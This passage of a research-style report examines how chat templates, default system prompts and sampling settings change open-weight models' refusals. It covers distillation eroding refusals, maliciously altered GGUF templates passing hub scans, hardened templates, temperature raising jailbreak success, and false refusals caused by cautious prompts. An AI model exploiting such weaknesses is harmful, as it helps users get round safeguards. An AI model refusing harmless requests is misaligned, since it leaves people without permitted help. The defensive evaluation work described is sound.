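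### Knowledge distillation

Budathoki and colleagues asked whether templates have a similar effect in knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each token. Companies use distillation to make a model that is cheaper to run but keeps much of the larger one's ability. The students were the three models from the format test, and their teachers were larger models from the same families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

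The researchers trained the students on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, formatted either with the model's chat template or in the plain layout. They then tested every student with its standard chat template, which a normal deployment would use. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each student complied with.

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After, plain layout | After, chat template |
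|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 27.36 | 30.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18 | 29.81 | 39.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 19.18 | 51.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56 | 14.25 | 19.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 34.93 | 40.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69 | 17.81 | 30.81 |

The chat template led to more harmful compliance than the plain layout in every row. The same was true on two other benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, though no rate there exceeded 11%. The Llama result for the plain layout on HarmBench may be unusual, because it fell to about 12.5% when the distillation used other mathematical objectives. The chat template's rate was still higher under those objectives, at more than 26%.

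However, the chat template also made the students more useful. The researchers scored ordinary answers by their overlap with reference answers, and Gemma's average rose from 22.35 to 30.18 with the chat template but only to 23.63 with the plain layout. An equal mix of the two formats raised it to 29.60, but Gemma still complied with 38.94% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

One explanation is that plain-layout training preserves refusals because it hardly affects how the model behaves in a chat. Measurements of the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, fit this explanation. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after distillation was at least 0.97 with the plain layout but only 0.53 to 0.75 with the chat template.

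The plain-layout students still complied with far more SORRY-Bench requests than the original models when tested in that same layout: 50.61% instead of 35.15% for Llama, 40.99% instead of 19.92% for Gemma, and 57.65% instead of 44.92% for Qwen. Some of the damage had evidently moved to a format that the deployment isn't supposed to use, so a developer who trains this way relies on the server to apply the right template every time.

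On SORRY-Bench, Gemma complied with 16.90% of requests when only the teacher used the chat template, 18.33% when only the student did, and 51.36% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but these figures suggest that the combination of the two matters more.

The experiments covered small models from 2024, one kind of harmless data and a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Automated judges scored the answers. The direction of the result is consistent enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages may not hold for larger or newer models.

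Hugging Face's current guide recommends applying the chat template to training data, which helps performance but, going by these results, weakens refusals. A developer can reasonably follow the guide, but should then test refusals again instead of relying on the original model's figures.

### Templates as inherited code

Few deployers write a template from scratch. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function in TRL, the company's training library, that copies the template from one model to another and adds any missing tokens. The original developers often release only full-precision weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF files that people run at home. Several people may therefore have handled a template before a deployer gets it.

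Copying a chat template also copies its mistakes. Palo Alto Networks reproduces the change history of Google's Gemma 4 repository, which includes fixes to how the official template handles tool calls and images. A GGUF file made before such a fix still contains the old template until someone rebuilds or edits the file.

Some users replace the publisher's template. Version 22.3 of *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* replaces the official templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8, and is meant to fix rendering errors, wasted tokens and stalled agents. In the forum thread *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user reported that the template recommended in vLLM's guide dropped the model's reasoning during tool calls, and that removing that override fixed the problem.

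These are good reasons to change a template, and they have nothing to do with safety. But swapping templates to fix tool calls also changes the format in which the model receives harmful requests. A refusal test would be sensible after such a change, just as it is after fine-tuning.

More worryingly, someone could change a template on purpose and redistribute it. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, looked for this in January 2026 for the software company Splunk. Hugging Face then listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson's program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to read the metadata.

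Removing duplicates and noise left around 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison reduced these to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. Hodgkinson found none that were malicious. The main warning sign was a difference between the template a repository displayed and the one inside the GGUF file. The differences found were stylistic or structural, or came from people adapting a model to other software.

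Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, so the figure of 50 is not a count of all the templates in use. Hodgkinson's result is reassuring about obvious tampering at the time of the study, but only if the filtering steps kept anything suspicious. It doesn't cover files uploaded since.

Fogel and colleagues showed that a tampered template can alter a model's behaviour and still pass the hub's automated security scans. They reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company decided this was not a vulnerability in its system but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

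LM Studio's position is hard to defend when applied to ordinary users, who have little reason to suspect that a model file contains a program. A developer can do a basic check by extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. The check works best when the two templates should be identical, because many organisations customise templates for legitimate reasons and each customisation shows up as a difference. GGUF files also carry no signature to prove who made them.

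### Using a template to strengthen refusals

A template can also make a model safer, because it runs on every request and controls how the user's text reaches the model. Fogel and colleagues wrote hardened templates that remove role markers from the user's message and label the rest as untrusted. This is meant to stop users from passing off their own text as instructions from the developer. These measures offer no protection if the template itself is malicious.

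The paper tested seven open-weight models with 100 adversarial requests each, taken from a collection of real attempts to get around refusals. It compared four set-ups: the ordinary model, a safety prompt, a hardened template, and both together. The combination raised the average refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points, from about 61% to 73%. The hardened template alone added about 8 points and the safety prompt alone about 6.

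Individual models varied considerably around the averages. Mistral refused 29% of the requests with or without the hardened template, but 46% with both the template and the safety prompt. Llama 3.1 refused 56% by default, 73% with the safety prompt and 70% with the template, but only 63% with both. With 100 requests per model, gaps of a few points could be chance. The Llama result is still a good reason to test safeguards together before deployment, since adding a second one doesn't necessarily help.

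The combined set-up produced only one false refusal (declining a harmless request by mistake) among 700 harmless questions. But those questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and few of them would look dangerous. A fairer test would use harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A publisher would need such a test before making a hardened template the default, because everyone who copied the model would also get any false refusals the template caused.

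## Default system prompts

A publisher can also include a safeguard in a default system prompt, which the software adds to each request when the developer hasn't written one. Meta tried this in 2023 with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models, and soon withdrew the prompt to reduce false refusals.

### The prompt that came with Llama 2

Meta's example code for running Llama 2's chat models at first added a system prompt of two short paragraphs by default. The first described the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and told it to answer as helpfully as possible while being safe. It ruled out harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content and asked for socially unbiased and positive answers. The second told the model to explain why if a question made no sense, instead of giving a wrong answer, and not to make up an answer if it didn't know one.

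*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, used the same prompt when human raters compared Llama 2 with its competitors. ChatGPT, which had no system prompt of its own, also received it. The largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT when both had the prompt, and 44% when ChatGPT ran without it. The raters therefore seem to have preferred ChatGPT's answers with the prompt, perhaps because they had been told to consider safety and honesty as well as helpfulness.

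Meta had already used similar prompts in training, through a technique called context distillation. It put a safety prompt in front of harmful requests, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the prompt. Using this technique on ordinary requests could make answers worse and cause more false refusals, so Meta limited it to adversarial requests and kept a new answer only if an automatic scoring model rated it higher than the original. The default prompt in the example code had neither restriction and preceded harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

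### Why Meta removed it

Meta wrote in its repository notes, which the code-sharing platform OpenI mirrors, that it had received community feedback and wanted to reduce false refusals. It gave "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as an example of their causes. Change 626 removed the system prompt as the default but kept it as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment. Meta also told developers that they should still run a separate safety classifier.

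The notes mention "evaluation and analysis" but give no figures, so they don't show how many false refusals the prompt had caused. The Llama 2 paper measures the effect of safety training instead. Touvron and colleagues found false refusals on only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, even with all their safety data in the training mix. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline requests that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and it rose as they added safety data.

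*Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the 0.05% figure "clearly very false". That figure covers only the ordinary requests. Someone testing a new model's limits will ask more borderline questions than the average user, so the low figure and the complaints can both be accurate. But the paper concedes that the safety tuning sometimes "goes too far", so removing the prompt could solve only part of the problem.

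Replicate's *A guide to prompting Llama 2* (14 August 2023) has a section headed "Get rid of the default system prompt". In its example, the largest Llama 2 chat model is asked how many vowels are in each colour of the rainbow. With the default prompt, the model declined to answer on the grounds that the question made no sense, and added that none of the colours had any vowels. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it tried to answer but miscounted.

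Replicate attributed the answer to the model being too cautious about causing offence. It seems more likely to have come from the prompt's second paragraph, which told the model to explain what was wrong with incoherent questions. If so, the instructions about accuracy could cause false refusals too. This is only one example, and the same prompt might have produced a different answer on another attempt.

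### What the prompt left behind

*Add support for Llama 2* (Arthur, 2023) added the model to the Transformers library on 18 July 2023. Hugging Face's tokenizer code for the model included the full text of Meta's system prompt and a switch called `use_default_system_prompt`, which was on by default in an early version and off by default in a later one.

If the developer supplied a system prompt, the template used it. If not, the template inserted Meta's text when the switch was on and left the model without a system prompt when it was off. Developers who had relied on the early default could therefore lose the safety prompt by upgrading the library, much as people who moved to Stable Diffusion 2 lost the safety checker.

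When Xenova copied the default template into a model's configuration file, the copy included the whole safety prompt behind the condition "false == true", apparently because the software had written the switch's value into the template. This condition can never be met, so the prompt is never used, and changing the switch no longer has any effect. Anyone who skims the file could easily conclude that the model runs with a safety prompt.

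The switch also spread to software for other models. The tokenizer code in Hugging Face's *bitnet_b1_58-3B* repository describes it as controlling the default system prompt "for Bitnet". MindSpore's *Source code for mindformers.models.llama.llama_tokenizer_fast* has the same switch in a different library. Both turn it off by default.

Volunteers who converted Llama 2 to other file formats also followed Meta's code. *Update prompt format*, by mike-ravkine, proposed making one conversion's prompt format match Meta's. The files' maintainer asked whether other formats needed the same change and whether it made a practical difference.

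Another community model page printed the entire safety prompt twice in its usage instructions, once for a first message and once for continuing a conversation. *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template* (clayp) proposed replacing both copies with a placeholder for the user's own system message. Instructions like these act as a default for people who paste them into their programs. After such an edit, a developer has to write a system prompt or leave it empty, and nothing on the page suggests including safety instructions.

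These leftovers make it harder to explain why deployments differ. In the forum thread *meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf weird responses*, a user's copy of Llama 2 gave odd answers that differed from those of Hugging Face's hosted version. One reply suggested that the switch might be responsible, and added that changes to Hugging Face's software over the years had probably caused some confusion about how to run the model.

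### What a safety prompt does to refusals

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 2 refused nearly all direct harmful requests without a safety prompt, so adding one could raise its refusal rate only slightly. Newer tests use harder requests and also measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant", and with a long safety prompt. The safety prompt covers suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. It instructs the model to decline warmly, suggest a practical step and refer the user to professional help. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model on about 7,000 examples of such refusals.

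They used two benchmarks. For SORRY-Bench, they sent 403 harmful requests as originally written and in 19 altered forms, such as rewordings meant to persuade the model. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 similar requests that are unsafe. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Set-up | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with altered versions | Refused unsafe XSTest requests | Refused harmless XSTest requests |
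|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 17.1 | 25.4 | 59.0 | 13.2 |
| Generic prompt | 13.2 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 12.4 |
| Safety prompt | 13.6 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no system prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 3.6 |

On the original SORRY-Bench requests, the one-line generic prompt worked as well as the long safety prompt. The safety prompt did better on altered versions of those requests and on XSTest's unsafe requests, but it nearly doubled false refusals, from 33 of the 250 harmless requests to 60. False refusals rose even though the prompt included instructions to treat educational questions as harmless and to avoid overreacting to sensitive topics.

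Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users ask. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound dangerous. At the XSTest rates, the safety prompt would prevent about 20 harmful answers and cause about 22 extra false refusals. If there were 2,000 such harmless requests, perhaps because the service is for nurses or crime writers, the prompt would cause about 216 extra false refusals for the same benefit. It would presumably raise the false refusal rate much less for ordinary requests, since XSTest's harmless questions are designed to provoke false refusals.

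The safety prompt also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, to 57.1%, from 62.1% with the generic prompt. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.

Other models show a similar pattern, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B system prompts that ranged from prioritising helpfulness to prioritising safety. Prompts that emphasised safety increased refusals of harmless questions. Even the bare instruction in the paper's title didn't make the model refuse everything.

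The researchers also tested a prompt that others had written to reduce false refusals, but it increased them on two of three models. The average rate over three sets of harmless questions rose from 32.57% to 46.36% for Llama 3 8B and from 14.77% to 22.69% for Qwen3-8B, while it fell slightly for Gemma 2 9B, from 41.21% to 39.87%. A developer therefore can't tell from a prompt's wording alone whether it will raise or lower refusals. A prompt that asks a model to distinguish real danger from apparent danger may also draw its attention to danger, which could explain the increases.

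*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests that they could identify only by combining passages from a long text. A system prompt asking the model to consider the harm in the combined information made all three tested models safer, but its effect on legitimate requests varied by model.

### Prompts compared with training

A system prompt is the easiest safeguard for a publisher to add to a finished model. It takes effect immediately, and a deployer can read it, adapt it to the application and remove it if it causes trouble. It can also compensate for safety lost in later training, as it did after Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on maths problems.

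In the Llama 2 template, a developer's own system prompt completely replaced Meta's default safety prompt. A shop that told its chatbot to be cheerful and discuss only shoes would have lost all of Meta's safety instructions, probably without realising they existed. Replicate's guide recommends system prompts as the best way to control a chat application without fine-tuning, and its first example is "You are a pirate". So the default probably affected people trying out the model more than finished products, which are more likely to have their own prompts. A library could keep the safety text and add the developer's prompt to it, but the two sets of instructions might then conflict.

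Safety training stays in the weights regardless of the system prompt or the software, although later fine-tuning can weaken it. It can also cause false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of these to the training examples. A harmful request contains innocent words and phrases as well as harmful ones, and the model can learn to refuse requests that contain either. In Touvron and colleagues' earlier borderline test, false refusals rose with the amount of safety data.

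Barmina and colleagues' fine-tuned model shows another weakness of training. It complied with none of the SORRY-Bench requests but refused only 17% of the unsafe XSTest requests, far fewer than the original model. A publisher who had run only SORRY-Bench would have released it with far too much confidence. The researchers think the model learned to handle the five areas in its training data and treated many other requests as outside its scope. The two benchmarks also used different automatic judges, which may explain part of the gap.

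Meta was probably right to stop applying the prompt by default, because Llama 2's training already covered most of what the prompt was for. This argument is weaker for models that have had little safety training or have been fine-tuned since their release. A safety prompt is worth adding to those models, but the deployer should test it on harmless requests from the actual application as well as on harmful ones.

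### What newer open-weight models insert

Later Llama models don't share a single default. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* (yuchenlin), users discuss an update that made Llama 3.1's template add a system message even when the developer had not supplied one. The message gives the model's knowledge cutoff date and today's date, but no safety instructions. One user complained that the hidden text was causing "massive headaches" and wanted developers to add it explicitly.

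According to pcuenq in *Update chat template*, the template for Llama 3.2's vision models includes a system prompt only if the user provides one. In a reply, Meta's account recommends using one only if the application gives the model tools to call.

Software built around a model can add another default system prompt. Llama Stack, a framework for building applications on Llama models, had a default prompt for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 that made them call tools too readily. In a 20-question test that ehhuang reported in *update the default system prompt for 3.2/3.3 models*, the model made five tool calls on each of 11 questions and answered only four of the 20 correctly. The prompt was changed to improve performance, not safety, but a developer who tests a model's refusals without Llama Stack and then deploys the model with it will have tested a different set-up from the one in use.

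IBM's Granite family has a more conventional default. *Add Default System Prompt*, by abrooks9944, moved a system prompt from a vision model's example code into the model's template, so developers no longer had to copy it. The prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". It is word for word the prompt that Touvron and colleagues listed for Vicuna, a 2023 chat model, and doesn't mention harmful content.

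Meta's documentation for Llama 4 offers an optional system prompt that developers can adapt. *Suggested System Prompt*, a repost of this advice, says that a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The suggested text describes a companionable, confident conversationalist who recognises when someone only wants to chat or be listened to. It is meant to counteract excessive caution, whereas Meta's optional prompt for Llama 2 asked the model to be more cautious. Given Qi and colleagues' results, a developer should check that the prompt reduces false refusals without making the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

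Willison (2026) reported in September that Meta had released a newer open-weight model than Llama 4, called Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and is designed for agents that carry out tasks with tools. Results from chat tests may not apply to a model like this, because a false refusal can interrupt a whole task and a harmful request may lead to an action as well as an answer.

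## Default sampling parameters

Sampling parameters control how the software picks each token of a model's answer. Publishers usually choose these settings to make text more accurate or more varied, not safer. But refusals are also generated token by token, so a setting meant to make short stories more varied can also change how reliably a model refuses.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

For every token it could produce next, a model computes a score called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

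p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so software treats that value as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. According to Mintlify's *sampling params*, a guide to vLLM's settings, vLLM decodes greedily and ignores top-k and top-p at temperatures below 0.01.

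Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user sends a harmful request, and the token that would begin a refusal leads its only rival, which would begin a compliant answer, by 2 logits. With two tokens, the formula simplifies to

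p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 / T))

The software picks the refusal token with probability 0.95 at a temperature of 0.7, 0.88 at 1.0 and 0.82 at 1.3. The competing token's chance rises from about 1 in 18 to more than 1 in 6, although the model's weights and the request are the same.

The cut-offs can change this result. If the software applies the temperature first and then a top-p of 0.9, the rival is removed at a temperature of 0.7, because the refusing token's probability alone reaches 0.9. At a temperature of 1.0 it doesn't, so the rival stays in. A top-k of 1 removes the rival at any temperature. A developer therefore can't tell from the temperature alone how random the output will be.

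A real model can refuse in many different words, and it can also start to comply and then stop. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) studied refusals in Qwen2.5-7B. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 91 harmful requests from one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2.0, which is far above normal defaults, 43% of the sampled answers to requests it had refused under greedy decoding differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. About half of these answers matched no known refusal opening, and the rest used different refusal wording.

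### What the software uses when nobody chooses

Transformers decodes greedily unless the developer or the model's files turn sampling on, in which case it defaults to a temperature of 1.0 and a top-k of 50, with no top-p limit. vLLM's own defaults are a temperature of 1.0 with no top-k or top-p limit, so it samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF files on personal computers, has long used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-k of 40, and in recent years a top-p of 0.95. In the two-token example, Transformers would select the refusing token every time, vLLM 88% of the time and llama.cpp 92% of the time.

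These values matter only where the publisher's generation_config.json doesn't set them or the software doesn't read that file, and publishers choose quite different values. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models come with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) lists a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, and a temperature of 1.1 and a top-p of 0.95 for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct.

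With DeepSeek's settings, the refusing token in the example has a probability of 0.97, so the top-p limit removes the competing token and the model always refuses. With Seed-OSS's settings, the competing token remains and is sampled about one time in seven.

That doesn't make Seed-OSS unsafe by default, because a well-trained model may favour refusal by much more than 2 logits. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, Seed-OSS gave unsafe answers to only 0.6% of requests without an attack. A high temperature is riskier for a model that favours refusal less strongly.

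### vLLM's change of default in 2025

vLLM used to apply its own neutral values unless the developer asked for the publisher's. vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*, an example program from that period, notes that the publisher's file was off by default to keep behaviour consistent with earlier versions. A developer who wanted it had to set an option to "auto". Version 0.8.0 reversed this, and the server began to read the file unless the operator told it not to.

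On 20 March 2025, a user reported that the new version of vLLM no longer responded to temperature (SorenNumind, 2025, *Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1*). The user had sent a string of ten random letters and digits to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, at a temperature of 10. In older versions, the model had produced random text until it reached the length limit, as expected at such a high temperature. In the new version, it always gave a sensible reply, such as that the message didn't seem to mean anything.

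A maintainer got the same result with Qwen2.5-VL but not with Llama or the text version of Qwen2.5. The cause was the publisher's file, which set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1. The server applied the requested temperature, which flattened the probabilities, but then discarded every token except the most likely one. In the two-token example, a temperature of 10 would lower the refusing token's probability to 0.55, and a top-k of 1 would then raise it to 1.

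The maintainers closed the report because they considered this a change in default behaviour, not a bug. SorenNumind confirmed that starting the server with an option to use vLLM's own values solved the problem.

vLLM's two interfaces also apply defaults differently. In the same discussion, a maintainer ran the model from a Python program instead of through the server, and a temperature of 10 produced the expected gibberish. Another maintainer explained that the Python interface uses the publisher's values only if the developer passes no sampling settings. If the developer sets even one, vLLM's own defaults replace the publisher's values for the rest. The server keeps the publisher's values for any settings the request omits. A developer could therefore test a model from Python at a temperature of 0.7, deploy it at the same temperature on the server in the same version of vLLM, and get different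 behaviour.

In *Add note regarding loading generation_config by default*, Wang added notes about the change to three pages of vLLM's documentation. The software also began to log a warning when the publisher's file overrides vLLM's defaults. The warning helps the operator who starts the server, but developers whose applications send requests to the server may never see the log.

The new default was a reasonable choice for quality, since publishers usually know which settings suit their models. Its effect on refusals probably varied. Many publishers recommend less randomness than vLLM's neutral values, so their models should have become slightly more consistent. A model with a recommended temperature of 1.1 and a loose top-p might have become either more or less consistent. Qwen2.5-VL became almost deterministic, which would make its refusals more predictable, but a request it answers badly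 once will nearly always get the same bad answer.

Changes to the file also have more influence when programs read it by default. In *Update generation_config.json*, now closed, chriswritescode proposed changing one model's file to stop the model from looping in SGLang, another serving program. Repetition is a good reason to adjust sampling, but such an edit can also affect refusals in every deployment that reads the file.

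### Measured effects on safety

Researchers reported in 2023 that changing decoding settings alone could weaken refusals in open models with safety training. Later work gives a better idea of how much this matters at commonly used temperatures.

Jiang and colleagues tested two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Safety fell as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made little difference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests that received five safe answers out of five dropped from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

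Part of this drop comes from requiring all five answers to be safe. At a temperature near zero, the five answers are almost identical, so they tend to be all safe or all unsafe. When the answers vary more, a request is more likely to get at least one unsafe answer, even if the average answer is no worse. At its default temperature of 0.6, the same model gave safe answers 35.3% of the time on a set of 60 harmful requests, but only 15.0% of the requests got five safe answers. The stricter measure is still useful because users can regenerate answers.

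*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern after safety training with PreSafe, a method that trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. Attacks succeeded more often as the temperature rose, and on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the success rate climbed sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Raising top-p and top-k also increased the success rate, but less.

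PreSafe reports its main results at a temperature of 0.6, where training cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 64.4% to 18.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 18.8% rate may not hold if the model is deployed at 1.0. PreSafe and SafeChain also used versions of the same two DeepSeek models, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other model families than it might seem.

### When garbled text looks safe

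Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report more detailed measurements in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested an early instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. They ran the model at six temperatures with a top-p of 0.9.

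Three automatic judges scored the answers. A Claude model labelled the answers to both benchmarks safe or unsafe. SORRY-Bench's own judge measured how often answers fulfilled the harmful request, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, checked the AILuminate answers. All figures are percentages, and lower values normally mean safer behaviour.

| Temperature | SORRY-Bench, Claude judge | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Claude judge | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
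|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

The results hardly change up to a temperature of 1.0. Between 1.0 and 1.3, the Claude judge's unsafe rate more than doubles on both benchmarks, but the rate of harmful answers falls sharply when SORRY-Bench's own judge scores the same answers. At 1.6, that judge classifies none of the answers as harmful.

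Latif and colleagues attribute the zero to degenerate output. A model that produces gibberish can't give usable instructions, so a judge that looks for fulfilled requests gives it a perfect safety score, even though the model hasn't refused anything and would presumably fail on harmless requests too. A safety test at a high temperature therefore needs a check that the answers make sense, or a set of harmless requests for comparison. In the last step, from temperature 1.3 to 1.6, the Claude judge's rates fall while Llama Guard's keeps rising.

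At a temperature of 1.0, the researchers also replaced top-p with either a top-k of 50 or min-p, which drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The Claude judge's rates stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on SORRY-Bench and at 6.4% on AILuminate. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' view that the choice of cut-off matters less than the temperature, at least at moderate temperatures. None of these studies tested values as strict as those in Qwen2.5-VL's file.

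Small differences in the table may be noise. When the researchers ran the same model again with greedy decoding, they got 3.0% instead of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, a difference of about four answers. Only 63% of the answers were identical across the two runs.

### Inconsistent refusals

An average can stay the same while individual decisions change. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose answers received different labels across seeds at the same temperature.

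| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The labels became less consistent as the temperature rose, but the models did not comply more. The rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, where it was 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to count as help. This is plausible because the experiment used no top-p or top-k limit, so the models could still sample very unlikely tokens. However, a temperature of 1.0 rarely makes a model's output incoherent.

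Across all 20 attempts, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests on average. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance, and the figure falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal.

The unstable requests were mostly ones where the right answer is debatable. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The model had presumably learned a firm rule about self-harm but not about copyright. In terms of the worked example, its lead for refusing was probably large on self-harm and close to zero on copyright, where even at a low temperature the model could either refuse or comply.

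Greedy decoding didn't make the answers fully repeatable either. Llama gave the same text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 on only 17.6%, probably because of small rounding differences on graphics processors. On nine requests, the judge also gave mixed labels to five identical answers from Qwen 2.5, so it caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0.

### Very high temperatures

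Howard and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, at temperatures up to 2.0. Temperatures that high used to produce gibberish, but newer cut-off methods keep the text readable, which has made high temperatures more practical for creative work. For every prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, the researchers sampled ten more answers. At 2.0, the seven models still gave a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average. The lowest result was 83.98%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak.

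Between 14.50% and 38.17% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal in ten attempts. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of failure per attempt, more than half would fail at least once in ten. Failures therefore seem to cluster on certain prompts, as they did in Larsen's tests. Garbled answers also explain part of the gap, because they lower the observed share but not the calculated one.

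Some of these lost refusals were improvements, because randomness led a model to answer a harmless question that it had wrongly refused under greedy decoding. About half of the 2,650 prompts were ones a model should answer, but the researchers counted every greedy refusal as worth keeping, including false refusals.

Their proposed fix runs in the serving software. The server first decodes a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, it continues greedily and returns the refusal as long as the text stays compatible with the list. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples the answer at the requested temperature. This raised the average at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts the model doesn't refuse.

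This would be an attractive option for a server to offer, since it allows a livelier writing style without changing how firmly the model refuses. It can't help with harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding, and it preserves false refusals as well as correct ones.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree on whether moving from about 0.6 to 1.0 is dangerous, which is the question most deployers care about. Chen and colleagues found a marked increase in successful attacks above 0.8. Latif and colleagues found almost no change up to 1.0, and Larsen found the least compliance at 1.0.

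One likely reason is the strength of the original refusals. The DeepSeek models were often close to complying, whereas the OLMo model gave unsafe answers to only a few percent of requests. By the softmax formula, a change in temperature matters much more when the refusing and complying tokens have close logits. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers the refusing token's probability by about 6.5 percentage points when it leads by 2 logits, but by only about 0.2 points when it leads by 6.

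Reasoning models also generate far more tokens before they answer, so random sampling has more chances to change the direction of the text. The requests differed too. Larsen used direct requests, while those in WildJailbreak are disguised, which presumably reduces the margin by which refusal is more likely than compliance. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is consistent with the results but untested.

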